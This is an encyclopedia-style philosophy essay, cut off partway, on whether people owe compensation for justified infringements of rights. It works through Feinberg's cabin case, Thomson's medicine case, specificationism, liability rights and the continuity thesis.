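# Compensation owed for justified infringements of others' rights

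## The cabin case, the medicine case and the terms they need

Someone who damages another person's property to save a life usually does nothing wrong, but most people think she owes the owner for the damage. Philosophers call an act a justified infringement if it goes against another person's right but is permissible, all things considered. The apparent debt is puzzling because people ordinarily have to pay others when they have agreed to or have wronged them, and a person who breaks into a shelter in an emergency has done neither. Much of the discussion goes back to a few cases that the American philosophers Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1976 and 1977.

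Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, asked his audience to imagine a backpacker caught in a life-threatening blizzard in high mountain country. She finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter and clearly private property. She smashes a window, climbs in and shelters for three days until the storm passes, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that she is surely justified in doing all this, and that almost everyone would agree she owes the owner compensation for the food, the window and the furniture, much as a borrower must return what she borrowed. The cabin was a side example in a lecture about euthanasia. Feinberg needed a clear example of a right that its holder keeps even while someone else permissibly acts against it, and he expected property rights to supply the most plausible ones.

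In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, an article of the same year, Thomson described a child who will die unless he soon gets a certain drug. The only supply within reach is in a locked box on someone's back porch, and the owner is out of town and can't be contacted in time. Thomson holds that the rescuers may break open the box and give the child the drug. Afterwards they must pay the owner "some, if not all," of the cost of repairing the box and replacing the drug. The owner may decline the money, but the rescuers must at least offer it.

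Thomson does not think that saving a life always justifies infringing an owner's rights. In a variant of the medicine case, the rescuers reach the owner by telephone, and the owner refuses. If the box and the drug mean little to the owner, she thinks the rescuers may go ahead anyway, because the refusal is indecent. If the owner values them immensely, and for no morally suspect reason, she thinks the rescuers must hold back, though she admits to considerable sympathy for the opposite view. Her examples of what one might have to destroy to save a life range from a toothpick to the last photograph of a dead mother to all the beautiful works of art in the world. She suggests that the more a right's holder cares about the thing it protects, the more stringent the right is, meaning that it takes more to outweigh it. The easy verdict on the original medicine case therefore depends on the owner's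 loss being modest, and so, presumably, does the verdict on the cabin. Fewer people would be sure of their answer if the hiker had kept warm by burning the manuscript of the owner's life's work.

The two cases differ in who benefits. The hiker breaks in to save herself, whereas the rescuers save somebody else's life and gain nothing. Anyone who thinks the hiker must pay because she benefited from the cabin will have trouble explaining why the rescuers must pay too, and Thomson reports that kind-hearted students are sometimes reluctant to make them pay.

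### Claims, duties and infringements

The word "right" has several meanings, and the one that matters for these cases is the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the standard definition, taken from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can be to refrain from acting. The cabin owner has a claim that the hiker stay out, so the hiker, like everyone else, has a duty to him to stay out. The owner also has a liberty to sit in his own cabin, which means only that he has no duty not to. That liberty alone would leave strangers free to come in and sit beside him.

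Owners can also waive their claims. If the cabin owner had invited the hiker in, the hiker would have had no duty to keep out, and no right would have been infringed. This is why the owner is absent in each case. Thomson accepts that rescuers may often assume the owner would have said yes, but she still counts them as acting without consent.

The hiker can consistently have a duty to stay out and be permitted to go in, because the definition of a claim settles only to whom B owes the duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it leaves open how strong the duty is. A real duty can be outweighed, and philosophers call such a consideration "pro tanto", meaning that it counts for something without being decisive. On this view, the hiker's survival overrides the owner's claim, which still applies to her. Feinberg accepted the consequence that people may sometimes justifiably fail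 to do their duty. Specificationists reject this view. They hold that the owner's claim had an exception for emergencies from the start, or lapsed when the emergency arose, so the hiker never acted against any claim.

*Self-Defense and Rights* (Thomson 1976) supplied the terms used in most of this debate. Thomson defines infringing a right as bringing about what the right-holder has a right against. If a man has a right that nobody punch him in the nose, whoever punches him there infringes it. Violating a right means infringing it and, in doing so, acting wrongly or unjustly. Every violation is thus an infringement, but some infringements may not be violations. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it, whereas a burglar who breaks the same window to steal the same food and sell it violates that right.

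Thomson drew this distinction in the Lindley Lecture, which she gave at the University of Kansas on April 5, 1976. Her example there was a child with a severe protein deficiency who will die unless he eats some protein quickly. The only source is a steak in the locked freezer of a rich neighbour who has gone away for the weekend. Feinberg borrowed the distinction, crediting her by name, in the Tanner Lecture he delivered at Michigan and Stanford in April 1977. He told the story of the cabin in the same lecture. Thomson restated the distinction in her 1977 article, using the drug instead of the steak.

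In ordinary speech, people do not distinguish "violate" from "infringe". Thomson suspected that the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose views on taxation she was criticizing in 1977, wrote "violate" where he meant "infringe". The difference matters because "nobody may violate a right" is close to a truism on her definitions, while "nobody may infringe a right" would require the hiker to freeze rather than use the cabin. Thomson calls a right absolute if nobody may ever infringe it, and she thought property rights were plainly not absolute.

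### Justification and excuse

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, distinguished justifying an act from excusing it. A person accused of doing something bad justifies the act if she accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, and excuses it if she admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility, or perhaps any. In his example, someone who has dropped a tea-tray justifies it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuses it by saying that there was a wasp.

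The hiker offers a justification if she says "I would have died, and it was only a window," and an excuse if she says "I was so cold and frightened that I could not think." If she has only an excuse, she wronged the owner, and her duty to pay looks like the familiar duty to repair a wrong. The debt is fully puzzling only if she was justified and so did nothing wrong.

Thomson considers the suggestion that the rescuers in the medicine case act wrongly but excusably, and gives two reasons for rejecting it. One is that if their act were wrong but excusable, a bystander could truthfully tell them "You ought not go ahead", and Thomson thinks this would be false. She offers this argument without great confidence, because she has no general account of what separates justified acts from excusable ones.

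Her other reason starts from the point, which everybody accepts, that nobody should blame the rescuers. Those who think the rescuers act wrongly need to explain why not, and none of the usual explanations is available. The owner did not provoke the rescuers into a rage, they know what they are doing, and they are not frantic with worry, because the child is not theirs. Thomson deliberately wrote "a child" rather than "our child", and she allows them to break open the box calmly, after weighing all the relevant considerations. The simplest reason for not blaming them is that they did nothing wrong.

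This argument puts the burden of proof on the opponent but is not itself a proof, because Thomson ends by assuming that the opposing view is false, and an opponent could still look for a less familiar excuse. The argument is stronger in the medicine case than in the cabin case, because a hiker who is afraid of freezing to death is in a state of mind that often excuses people. To get Thomson's result in the cabin case, one has to imagine a calmer hiker, such as an experienced mountaineer who judges that she will not survive the night in the open and picks out the cheapest pane to break. Most people would presumably judge her just as they judge the frightened hiker, and if so, fear was not what made the break-in acceptable.

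The boundary is less clear when people act on false beliefs. Suppose the storm was about to blow over and the hiker could not have known. Baron (2004), in *Justifications and Excuses*, asks whether a person with a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse, and notes that philosophers and lawyers disagree considerably about how to understand the distinction. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes a computer glitch that sends an email from one person's account giving another person permission to do something. The recipient acts on it, and the supposed sender suffers a serious loss. Spafford concludes that the recipient wrongs the supposed sender but is not to blame, which makes this a case of excuse. In the cabin and medicine cases as Feinberg and Thomson told them, by contrast, the danger is real and the act is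 permissible.

### The compensation thesis

Spafford also states the common judgment about the debt precisely, in what he calls the compensation thesis. Suppose C has a claim that A not do a certain thing, and A does it anyway, imposing a cost on C. Because of this act, A acquires a duty to compensate C for at least part of that cost, and nobody else acquires a similar duty.

The thesis does not require wrongdoing, so it covers both the hiker and the burglar. It applies only when the infringement imposes a cost. A hiker who found the cabin door open, sat on the floor until the storm passed and disturbed nothing would have infringed the owner's claim but would owe nothing under the thesis. The duty falls on whoever infringed the claim. In the medicine case, that means the people who broke open the box and took the drug, even though only the child benefited. The phrase "at least part" leaves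 the amount open. Under the thesis, the hiker owes compensation only if the owner had a claim against her, which specificationists deny.

Spafford, who rejects the thesis, lists Feinberg among the philosophers who hold it. He says that Thomson accepted it in her later work with some exceptions, including one for people who infringe a claim blamelessly. Her 1977 article fits the thesis only loosely, because in it she wanted the rescuers and the owner to share the cost of saving the child. She therefore avoided the word "compensation", which she had used without hesitation in the lecture a year earlier.

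Compensation differs from apology, punishment, charity and gratitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a starving man who eats a pie cooling on someone's window sill should both apologise and, if he can, compensate the owner. These duties are separate. An apology acknowledges the person whose right was infringed, and Spafford thinks that a blameless infringer must apologise but need not bear the cost alone. Punishment is a response to wrongdoing, and the hiker did no wrong. Charity is a response to need, whereas the cabin owner can ask for the price of his window however rich he is. Gratitude is a response to a benefit, and the hiker could be grateful to the owner and still leave his window broken.

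If the hiker does owe the owner for the window, her debt may show that his claim still held during the blizzard, as Feinberg and Thomson both argued. But the debt may have some other source, in which case it is not evidence about his claim. Fault cannot be the source. Benefit might be, but then it is hard to see why the rescuers should pay rather than the child or his family. Even people who agree about the source can disagree about whether the hiker owes the full price of the furniture or only a share, and whether anyone else should contribute.

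Some similar cases are harder. Thomson thought in her 1976 lecture that a person who saves her own life by killing someone who threatens it through no fault of his own owes compensation. She also thought that the driver of a runaway trolley who turns it away from five people and kills one owes nothing to the dead man's heirs. Anyone who believes that compensation is owed for justified infringements has to explain how these two killings differ, and what payment could do for a victim who is dead. In the cabin and medicine cases, the loss has already happened by the time anyone asks about money, which leaves open what a person owes to people she justifiably endangers but does not harm.

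## Whether the debt shows that a right was infringed

Feinberg and Thomson both used the debt as evidence about the owner's rights. They reasoned backwards, from what the hiker has to do after the storm to what the owner could claim from her during it. For the cabin, the argument is this:

1. The hiker owes the owner compensation.
2. She would not owe him compensation unless she had infringed a right of his.
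3. So she infringed a right of his, and he must still have held it during the storm.
4. She acted permissibly.
5. So it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right.

Feinberg's version of the second premise is that if the owner had no right for the hiker to infringe, "one could hardly have a duty to compensate him", though sympathy or charity might still be appropriate. Thomson made the point about the medicine case by asking "why would we have to pay you some of the costs" of taking the box and the drug if their owner had no right that the rescuers leave them alone.

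The argument is valid, and most people accept that the hiker owes something and that she acted permissibly. The dispute is mainly about the linking premise, that there is no debt without an infringement. If it is true, specificationism is hard to defend, because specificationists hold that a permissible act never infringes a right.

### Three ways to keep a right absolute

Feinberg's cabin example comes from a discussion of absolute rights, by which he meant rights that their holders keep in all possible circumstances. He asked whether the right to life could be absolute when many people who believe in it also accept killing in war and in self-defence, and he described three ways philosophers had tried to preserve an absolute element in it.

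Under the method of presumptiveness, which he took from William Frankena, a right is permanent only as a presumption. Everyone always has a prima facie right to life, so anyone who interferes with it needs a justification. When someone else's right is more stringent, the presumption fails and the person has no actual right in that situation. On this account, the cabin owner had a presumption in his favour all winter, and the hiker's danger rebutted it for three days.

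Someone who uses the method of full factual specification treats "everyone has a right not to be killed" as shorthand for a much longer statement that includes every exception and priority rule, and so holds in every case. Feinberg thought this statement would fill a book that nobody had written. He also thought that any definite list of exceptions would divide the people who now agree about the right to life into "a hundred quarreling sects", disputing abortion and capital punishment. They could all accept only much narrower claims, such as that it is always wrong to shoot a normal adult in the back of the head for money to spend on luxuries. A philosopher who relies on this method can call human rights absolute only by admitting that nobody knows exactly which rights they are.

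On the method of justified infringement, the owner keeps his actual right throughout the emergency, and the hiker permissibly infringes it. Such a right can be absolute in Feinberg's sense, because its holder never loses it, but it is not absolute in Thomson's sense, because others may sometimes infringe it.

Feinberg did not think one method had to serve for every case. He borrowed Thomson's example of a child tied to the front of a tank whose driver is coming to kill you. You have an anti-tank gun and nowhere to hide, so you fire and kill them both. Feinberg distinguished the two deaths by whether you would owe anyone something for them. He thought you would owe nothing to the driver's heirs, and that the driver's right to life, suitably presumed or specified, may not have covered this situation. But you would have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents,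 and he took this to mean that you had infringed her right to life without violating it.

He conceded that a critic could describe the cabin case by either of the other methods, but said that the critic would then have to reject the way most people understand property. His evidence was that the hiker should thank the owner, regret the damage and pay for it. The thanks and regret are weak evidence that a right was infringed, because a hiker who sheltered in a public refuge hut might be grateful to whoever stocked it, and sorry to have used the last of the firewood, without having infringed anyone's right. His argument therefore depends on the duty to pay.

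### Exceptions in the right and conditions on it

Spafford describes two forms of specificationism and cites 1995 papers by Russ Shafer-Landau and Christopher Heath Wellman as examples. On Shafer-Landau's approach, the exception is part of the content of the right, so the owner's claim is only that the hiker not use the cabin when her survival does not depend on using it. He held that claim before, during and after the storm, and she never went against it. On Wellman's approach, the owner's claim is that the hiker stay out, but he has it only while her survival does not depend on coming in. The storm removed his claim, so he had none when she broke the window.

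Either way, we can see why the hiker may go in without weighing the owner's right against her life. Claims also keep a very simple connection with action, because you must honour any claim that someone has against you. The debt is harder to explain. A specificationist might deny that there is one, and regard the payment as something the hiker ought to make but the owner cannot demand. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, gives an example of such a duty. Alfred and Bert are taking notes at a lecture when Alfred's pencil breaks. Bert, who has plenty, ought to lend him one, but Alfred has no claim to it. The broken window seems different, since most people think that the owner may send the hiker a bill.

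Thomson's book, published before either of those papers, also contains a long reply to both forms of specificationism. She began with promises. Someone promises C a banana, later promises D a banana, and then finds that he has only one. He cannot be required to keep both promises. A person who believes that all claims are absolute might say that each promise creates a claim only if the promisor ought to keep it, which resembles Wellman's approach. Or that person might say that each promise does create a claim, but that the claim is to be given a banana if and only if the promisor ought to give it, which resembles Shafer-Landau's.

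She objected that this gets the order of reasoning backwards. We normally work out what we ought to do partly by asking who has claims against us, but on these accounts we could not know who has claims until we had worked out what we ought to do. A specificationist can avoid the circle by naming the exception directly, as Spafford does with survival. But an exception for survival alone gives the wrong answer if Thomson was right that rescuers must sometimes leave a treasured possession alone. The exception would also have to mention how much the owner cares about the possession, what else the hiker could do, and much more, and whoever drew up the list would presumably do it by asking in each case what the hiker may do. The specificationist can reply that this is only how we discover people's rights, not what determines them. I think the objection still holds as a complaint about usefulness,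 because a right can't help the hiker decide what to do if nobody can state it until that question is settled.

Her other objection concerns what people must do before and after they infringe a claim. A manufacturer contracts to deliver 100 widgets to company C next Friday, and then makes the same contract with company D. Because of a problem with his supplier, he can make only 100. C would lose $1,000 without its widgets and D would lose $800. Thomson thought that he must warn both companies and try to buy a release from one of them. If there is no time, he may deliver to C, but he must then cover at least part of D's loss. If D had no claim, D would have nothing to release him from. She said the same about land. A man whose sick child needs to reach hospital may cross a neighbour's property, but if he will ruin plants the neighbour depends on for his living, he should ask first if there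 is time and otherwise pay afterwards for at least some of the damage.

Thomson concluded that the simplest explanation of all this is that D and the neighbour had claims throughout. This argument is more modest than her rhetorical question of 1977. It requires only that claims explain these duties better than anything else does, so the linking premise no longer has to hold without exception. Philosophers continued to dispute whether the theory of rights needs a separate category of infringements. John Oberdiek tried to rebut Thomson's arguments for the category in *Lost in Moral Space*. Andrew Botterell defended it in *In Defence of Infringement* (2008), but Oberdiek was not persuaded.

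### Debts without infringements

The linking premise does not hold in every case. Feinberg himself compared the hiker with a borrower, who owes a debt but infringes no right, because the owner consented to the loan. An insurer owes money when a house it insures burns down, although it had no duty to prevent the fire. Someone whose bank credits her account by mistake has to return the money, even if she has done nothing.

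Defenders can narrow the premise to exclude the borrower and the insurer, who agreed to pay, and the account holder, who has money she is not entitled to keep. The rescuers in the medicine case made no agreement, and they have nothing of the owner's left because the child has swallowed the drug. If they owe a debt, it must have another source, and an infringement is the obvious candidate. The medicine case is therefore better evidence than the cabin case, where the hiker might owe the owner for the benefit alone.

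But Thomson's 1977 proposal that the rescuers and the owner share the cost weakens the inference. On that proposal, the payment only reduces the owner's loss to the same level as theirs, and does not repay him for a wrong. Another case in the same article suggests that people can have a duty to share a burden without having infringed anyone's right. In a state of eleven people, one will die without a certain drug. Eight of the others could together save him by giving up most of their own supplies, while the remaining two have plenty and refuse to contribute. Thomson thought it unfair that the eight should bear the whole burden. If they bear it anyway, her reasoning apparently implies that the two owe the eight something for what they gave up, despite having taken nothing from them. If that debt can arise from fairness alone, perhaps the rescuers' debt does too, and the owner's right is not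 needed to explain it.

Fairness of this kind does not explain why the people who broke the box should pay before anyone else. If the child's need is a burden on everybody, a neighbour who slept through the rescue owes as much as the rescuers do. Thomson addressed this in 1990. She thought that if a man damages his neighbour's land to save a third person's child, the neighbour may have to bear some of the cost, but the man cannot make others pay the full cost of his altruism.

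Causing the loss isn't enough to explain why the rescuers pay first, though a critic might say it is. Thomson mentions an example of Charles Fried's, in which somebody rents the flat next to yours because you and your friends regularly play chamber music in yours. If you stop playing, you make him worse off, but you never invited him to rely on the music, and presumably you owe him nothing. The drug's owner, unlike this tenant, had a right to what he lost. So some right of the owner's seems to help explain the debt, although it may not be a right that the rescuers leave the box alone while a child is dying.

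Philosophers debated the inference from debt to infringement in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in the 1980s. The journal published Phillip Montague's "Rights and Duties of Compensation" in 1984, and a single issue in 1985 contained Nancy Davis's "Rights, Permission, and Compensation", a comment by Peter Westen, and Montague's response to both. Spafford counts Davis among those who accept the compensation thesis, and cites her for the worry that it would be unfair to leave the costs with the person whose right it was. That worry supports the claim that infringing a right creates a debt, whereas the linking premise is the converse claim that a debt implies an infringement. A specificationist could share Davis's worry and still deny that the cabin owner had a right against the hiker at the time.

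According to Spafford, Montague responded with cases in which the infringer is not the person who benefits, as in the medicine case. If benefit cannot explain why the rescuers owe compensation, there is one fewer alternative to the view that they owe it because they infringed a right. But the same cases cast doubt on whether it is the rescuers who owe the money.

Thomson reports that Westen quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams for the rule that a person who takes another's property to save his own life has a defence to a charge of larceny but must still pay damages in tort. Westen took such a person to have infringed a property right without committing a crime, and Thomson adopted the proposal. The proposal shows that a legal system can coherently excuse an act from punishment and still treat it as contrary to someone's right. But the damages alone don't establish which right was infringed.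 Peter Jaffey points out that lawyers normally use "claim" to mean a right of action, which is different from a claim in Hohfeld's sense. The cabin owner may well have a claim in the lawyer's sense to money for his window, but that doesn't settle whether he had a claim in Hohfeld's sense that the hiker stay out.

### Infringements without debts

Someone can also go against a claim and owe nothing. Philippa Foot, whom Thomson quotes, imagined missing an appointment because she had stopped to help the victim of an accident. She would say that she was sorry, but she would not apologise and would certainly not have to "make restitution". Thomson found this "remarkably cavalier", but allowed that a missed appointment usually causes only inconvenience, and that it is hard to imagine what restitution for that would be.

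Thomson herself accepted many exceptions. A person who breaks a promise does not have to cover a loss caused by a freak accident or by the other person's unreasonable reliance. If Thomson promises to be in her office at four o'clock and a student stakes his house and car on it, he is responsible for any loss. Nobody can make up for the loss of a life. Sometimes the victim can bear the loss far more easily than the infringer, or an insurance scheme covers it.

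These cases are consistent with the linking premise, on which an infringement is necessary for a debt but not sufficient. But they undermine Feinberg's appeal to missing debts. He supported his view of the tank driver by observing that nobody would acknowledge a duty to compensate the driver's heirs. If an infringement can leave no debt, the lack of a debt is weak evidence that there was no infringement. The trolley driver who owes nothing to the dead man's heirs may have infringed no right, or may have infringed one and owe nothing for some other reason.

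### A right to reimbursement

A specificationist who wants to keep the debt can write it into the owner's right, as Thomson showed in 1977. Besides stringency, she considered that rescuers might have to leave a treasured possession alone because they could never repay the owner for it. This led her to distinguish two rights. The simple right is that nobody break the box and take the drug without the owner's consent. The complex right is that nobody do so both without his consent and without reimbursing him for at least some of the cost.

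| What the rescuers do | Simple right | Complex right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | No infringement | No infringement |
| Take the drug and pay | Infringement | No infringement |
| Take the drug and do not pay | Infringement | Infringement |

Thomson was willing to say that the owner has both the simple right and the complex one. The child's need overrides the simple right but not the complex one, so rescuers who took the drug without paying for it would violate the complex right. She imagined that the complex right was more stringent, though a sufficiently grave need could override it as well.

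The complex right explains the debt without the simple one. If the rescuers must not both take the drug and fail to pay, and they have taken it, it follows that they must pay. If the owner has only this complex right, rescuers who pay have infringed nothing. The debt would then show that the owner had a right, but not that anyone had infringed it.

Gerald Gaus held a position of this sort. *12 Gerald Gaus contra David Schmidtz* (2020) describes a "liability right", which lets others use a thing without the owner's consent if they compensate him. According to *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), a blog post that defends the idea of overridden rights, Gaus held that the blizzard turns the cabin owner's right into a liability right. On this view, the hiker who pays for the window has given the owner everything he could claim from her.

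Owners cannot have only liability rights. If they did, a hiker who wanted a weekend in the mountains could break into the cabin in fine weather, leave money for the owner and wrong nobody. Thomson made the corresponding point about promises in 1990. Other things being equal, a promisor ought to do what he promised, so he is not free to choose between doing it, getting a release and paying compensation.

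Gaus's position avoids this objection, since on his view the owner's right changes only when the blizzard comes. Thomson saw that someone could combine an exception for emergencies with a requirement to pay when the exception applies. She replied only that the belief in absolute claims was supposed to make the theory of rights simpler. That is a fair reply to people who want simplicity, but it does not show that the combined view is false.

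A penniless hiker is a harder case for specificationists. She knows she will never be able to pay for the window, and hardly anyone would tell her to stay outside and freeze. If the owner's right during a blizzard is that she not use the cabin without paying, she permissibly infringes that right. To avoid this result, specificationists have to add another clause, perhaps that she pay if and when she can. In a passage Thomson quotes from *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 case about a ship that damaged a dock in a storm, the Minnesota court similarly assumed that a starving man may take what he needs to live but must pay for it once he is able to. Specificationists can always avoid admitting an infringement by adding enough clauses, so the debt will not force them to give up their view. But the owner's right explains less with each added clause, because each is there only to match a verdict that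 people had already reached.

### Asking first, and keeping people out

If the owner's right during the blizzard is only a right to payment, a hiker with a working telephone has little reason to ring him before she breaks the window. On Thomson's account, she should ask if there is time, because he can release her from a duty she would otherwise breach. Thomson also suggested that a man who crosses a meadow on the way to hospital, doing no harm, would do well to tell its owner later. Something still seems due to the owner even though there is no loss to pay for.

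This is evidence, but not strong evidence. The hiker may go in even if the owner refuses for no good reason, so whether she may enter doesn't depend on his permission. She might call him out of courtesy, or to find out where he keeps the spare key and which chair belonged to his grandfather. The duty to ask is most convincing in the widget case, where each company could reasonably hold out for a price.

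Critics of overridden rights can make a point of their own about what the owner may do. Suppose he is at home when the hiker arrives, and he bolts the door. Most people think that he must let her in. It is then hard to see how he can still have a right to keep her out. Thomson turned this thought into an argument about the man with the sick child, which has three steps:

- If the neighbour has a claim that the man stay off his land, the neighbour may keep him off.
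- If the neighbour may keep him off, the man ought to stay off.
- So if the neighbour has a claim that the man stay off, the man ought to stay off.

But the man may cross, so on this argument the neighbour has no claim. Thomson rejected the first step. In her example, someone who detests the pink plastic flamingo on your front lawn goes for it with a sledgehammer, and you could stop him only by shooting him in the foot. You must let him smash it, though you had a claim that he not do so and can sue him afterwards. Harmful side effects can also make it wrong to enforce a claim. If a shout would stop him but would also startle a bystander off a cliff, you must keep quiet. Keeping the man off the land would likewise cause the child's death, so the neighbour has a claim that he may not enforce. *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* similarly holds that the hiker's situation overrides the cabin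 owner's right without annulling it, and that the amends she owes him are a sign of this.

The flamingo and cabin cases are not quite alike. The man with the sledgehammer is in the wrong, and he is protected only because stopping him would take drastic means. The cabin owner has to let the hiker in for her own sake, and she may even have a claim that he not stop her. That claim is consistent with his having a claim that she stay out, odd as this sounds. In Thomson's example, C owns a salad and promises not to stop D from eating it, but leaves D on his honour not to eat it. D has a claim that C not stop him, and C keeps his claim that D leave the salad alone. Whether the cabin owner also keeps his claim depends on other evidence, mainly the debt.

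### Whether the argument goes in a circle

Spafford says that philosophers who infer an infringement from the debt presuppose the compensation thesis, according to which a costly infringement creates a debt. The numbered argument does not strictly need that thesis. Its linking premise is that a debt requires an infringement, and a person could accept either claim and reject the other. Thomson's later version does rely on at least a qualified form of the thesis, because she uses the owner's claim to explain the debt, and it cannot explain the debt unless infringing a claim tends to leave people owing something.

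The argument from the debt to an infringed right need not be circular. Specificationists can accept the compensation thesis too, since it implies only that the hiker owes a debt if she infringed a claim, and they deny that she did. People also judge that she should pay before they have any theory of rights. But the argument could still be circular, depending on what "compensation" means. Feinberg distinguished it from charity and sympathy just where he needed it to indicate a right. If it means repayment to someone whose right one has infringed, accepting the first premise requires already accepting the conclusion. If it means only money to cover a loss, the linking premise must be defended against the cases of the borrower, the insurer and the two people with plenty of the drug.

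Thomson's account of claims raises a related problem. She proposed that the owner's having a claim against the hiker is equivalent to a constraint on the hiker's behaviour, which includes a need to pay afterwards if the hiker infringes the claim without a release. The debt is then part of the claim. Finding the debt gives some reason to expect the rest of the claim, but it is odd to say that the whole claim explains one of its parts.

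Her proposal also brings overridden rights very close to Feinberg's presumptive ones. Thomson invited philosophers who prefer to talk of prima facie rights to write "pf" before the word "rights" wherever they liked. She thought they had overlooked the need to ask for a release and to pay, but could add both to their account. Once they do, an outweighed prima facie right has all the same consequences as an overridden right, so nobody could use the cabin owner's debt to choose between the two.

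Spafford rejects the compensation thesis, partly because he thinks it is unfair to blameless infringers. If he is right, the argument loses much of its support. On the egalitarian view he prefers, people who start out equal should share the costs of a blameless choice equally, whether or not the choice infringed a claim, so a payment on that basis is no evidence of an infringement. The argument might instead be based on apology, since Spafford thinks a blameless infringer owes one and a person who merely imposes a cost does not. But he had in mind people who act wrongly on misleading evidence, and the hiker did nothing wrong. It is less clear that she owes the owner an apology, rather than thanks and an explanation, than that she should pay for his window.

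## Why a justified act could create a duty to pay

Philip Montague, who took part in the debate of the 1980s, thought that the hiker owes the owner nothing. Loren Lomasky quotes his reason in a chapter of John Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991). A vandal owes compensation for the property he damages, and Montague found it "extremely implausible" that both the vandal and the hiker should owe it. Gerald Gaus, in another chapter of the same book, distinguishes harms from wrongs in a way that suggests an answer. Money can repay a harm, but no transfer of resources can put right the disrespect that a wrong shows to its victim. So the hiker and the vandal may owe the owner the same sum for the same window, and the vandal also owes him something other than money for the disrespect.

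This answers Montague but doesn't explain why the hiker owes compensation. Lomasky points out that if a meteor had hit the cabin, the owner might deserve sympathy or even charity, but nobody would have a duty to compensate him. The hiker's act seems no more open to criticism than a meteor strike, yet most people think she has to pay.

### What remains of the original duty

Theorists of tort law, the law of civil injuries, often treat a duty to compensate as the continuation of an earlier duty. The legal philosopher John Gardner called his version the continuity thesis. In an example of his that Spafford discusses, bus passengers have a duty to pay the fare in advance, because fares reward the company for running buses and so encourage it to continue. A passenger who forgets can no longer pay in advance, but the reason for paying still applies to her, and she can do the next best thing by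 posting the company a cheque.

Steel's *Compensation and Continuity* (2020) distinguishes three theories of this kind. According to one, the original duty continues; according to another, the victim's right does; and according to Gardner's, the underlying reasons do. Steel argues that all three are defensible when properly stated, but he starts from the idea that wrongdoers sometimes have to compensate their victims. The hiker is not a wrongdoer, so we still need to check whether each theory works when something else outweighed the original duty.

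The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib argues that a breach cannot end a duty, because people could then, absurdly, discharge their duties by breaching them. An outweighed duty could continue in the same way. During the storm, the hiker's survival outweighed her duty not to break the window. A week later she can pay a glazier without risking her life, so her survival no longer outweighs the duty. But she can't comply now with a duty not to break the window. Gardner thought that the duty itself therefore ends, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Anyone who says that the same duty continues has to describe it more broadly, perhaps as a duty not to leave the owner worse off through her actions.

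Arthur Ripstein, another theorist of private law, holds that rights survive their own violation. Weinrib similarly thinks that an owner stays connected to his property even after it has ceased to exist, and that others must respect the connection. If the hiker burned the owner's chair, she must still treat him as someone entitled to a chair, which she can do only by replacing it or paying for it. This reasoning applies even if she did not act wrongly, but it requires the owner to have held his right during the storm, so it is unavailable to a specificationist who thinks the storm removed the right. It also seems to imply that someone must replace a chair destroyed by a meteor, since the owner is presumably just as entitled to it as before, yet nobody has to. Defenders of this view have to add that the hiker, unlike the meteor, acted against the owner's right, but then the infringement explains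 the duty to pay at least as much as the survival of the right does.

Gardner's version explains the hiker case best. The loss to the owner was a reason not to break his window. It was still a reason during the storm, though a weaker one than the hiker's survival, and now it is a reason to pay him. *Compensation and Continuity* allows this reading, because Steel lets readers who deny that an outweighed duty makes an act wrong in any sense substitute "strong reasons" for such duties. Even a specificationist could accept it by saying that the owner's right had an exception for blizzards but the reasons for giving him the right did not. If the debt comes from those reasons, it is not evidence that the hiker infringed the owner's right.

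The continuity thesis has been very influential among lawyers, but also much disputed. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* lists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, Stephen Smith, Victor Tadros and Charlie Webb among its critics. According to *Compensation and Continuity*, Smith and Tadros think wrongdoing is significant in itself. If so, a theory that traces the victim's compensation to reasons that existed before the wrong may leave out what is most important about the wrong. This is a serious objection to the theory's account of the vandal's debt, but almost a point in its favor for the hiker's debt, because a theory that does not rely on wrongdoing can apply to someone who did no wrong. *Remedial consistency in private law* denies that the continuity thesis justifies compensation for wrongs at all, but also argues that rights to compensation do not generally rest on wrongdoing.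 Boonzaier (2020), in *Duties in Tort Law and its Theory*, likewise argues that a breach of duty is not a necessary or general feature of torts. If these arguments are right, the hiker's debt is less unusual than it seems.

Spafford has two objections that apply to the hiker as much as to the vandal. One is that compensation does not serve the purpose of every duty. If the owner keeps his cabin locked because he cannot bear the thought of strangers in it, paying for the window does not serve the interest that the lock protected.

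Spafford also objects that the continuity thesis does not explain why the hiker in particular should pay. A second passenger, who paid her own fare, also has reason to want the buses to keep running, and a cheque from her would help the company just as much as one from the passenger who forgot to pay, so the two seem to be in the same position. By the same reasoning, a farmer in the valley who has never been near the cabin had the same reason as the hiker to want the window whole, and so has the same reason to pay for it now. Spafford argues that replying that only the hiker failed to act on this reason begs the question, because it assumes that going against a duty creates a special debt, which the argument was supposed to prove.

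But the bus fare may be a misleading example. The reason to pay it concerns the company's income, which anyone can add to. The reason to leave a cabin alone may instead be a reason for each of us not to make its owner worse off through our own conduct. The farmer has fully acted on that reason, while the hiker has not and can come closer to doing so by paying. This account explains why the farmer owes nothing, and it does not assume that infringements create debts. Critics can still object that it explains rather little, since a reason not to leave people worse off through one's own conduct is already very close to a reason to compensate them.

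### A duty that she can satisfy by paying

Bedke (2010), in *Explaining Compensatory Duties*, makes compensation part of the original duty. He argues that we cannot derive a duty to compensate from an intrusion on somebody's right or from a breach of a duty not to harm. He derives it from a "wide-scope" duty either not to harm people or to compensate them for the harm. The term comes from the logic of obligation, where the scope of a duty is the part of the sentence that the word "ought" governs. Write H for "the hiker harms the owner", C for "the hiker compensates the owner" and O for "it ought to be that". Two quite different principles are then available:

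- Narrow scope: if H, then O(C).
- Wide scope: O(not-H or C).

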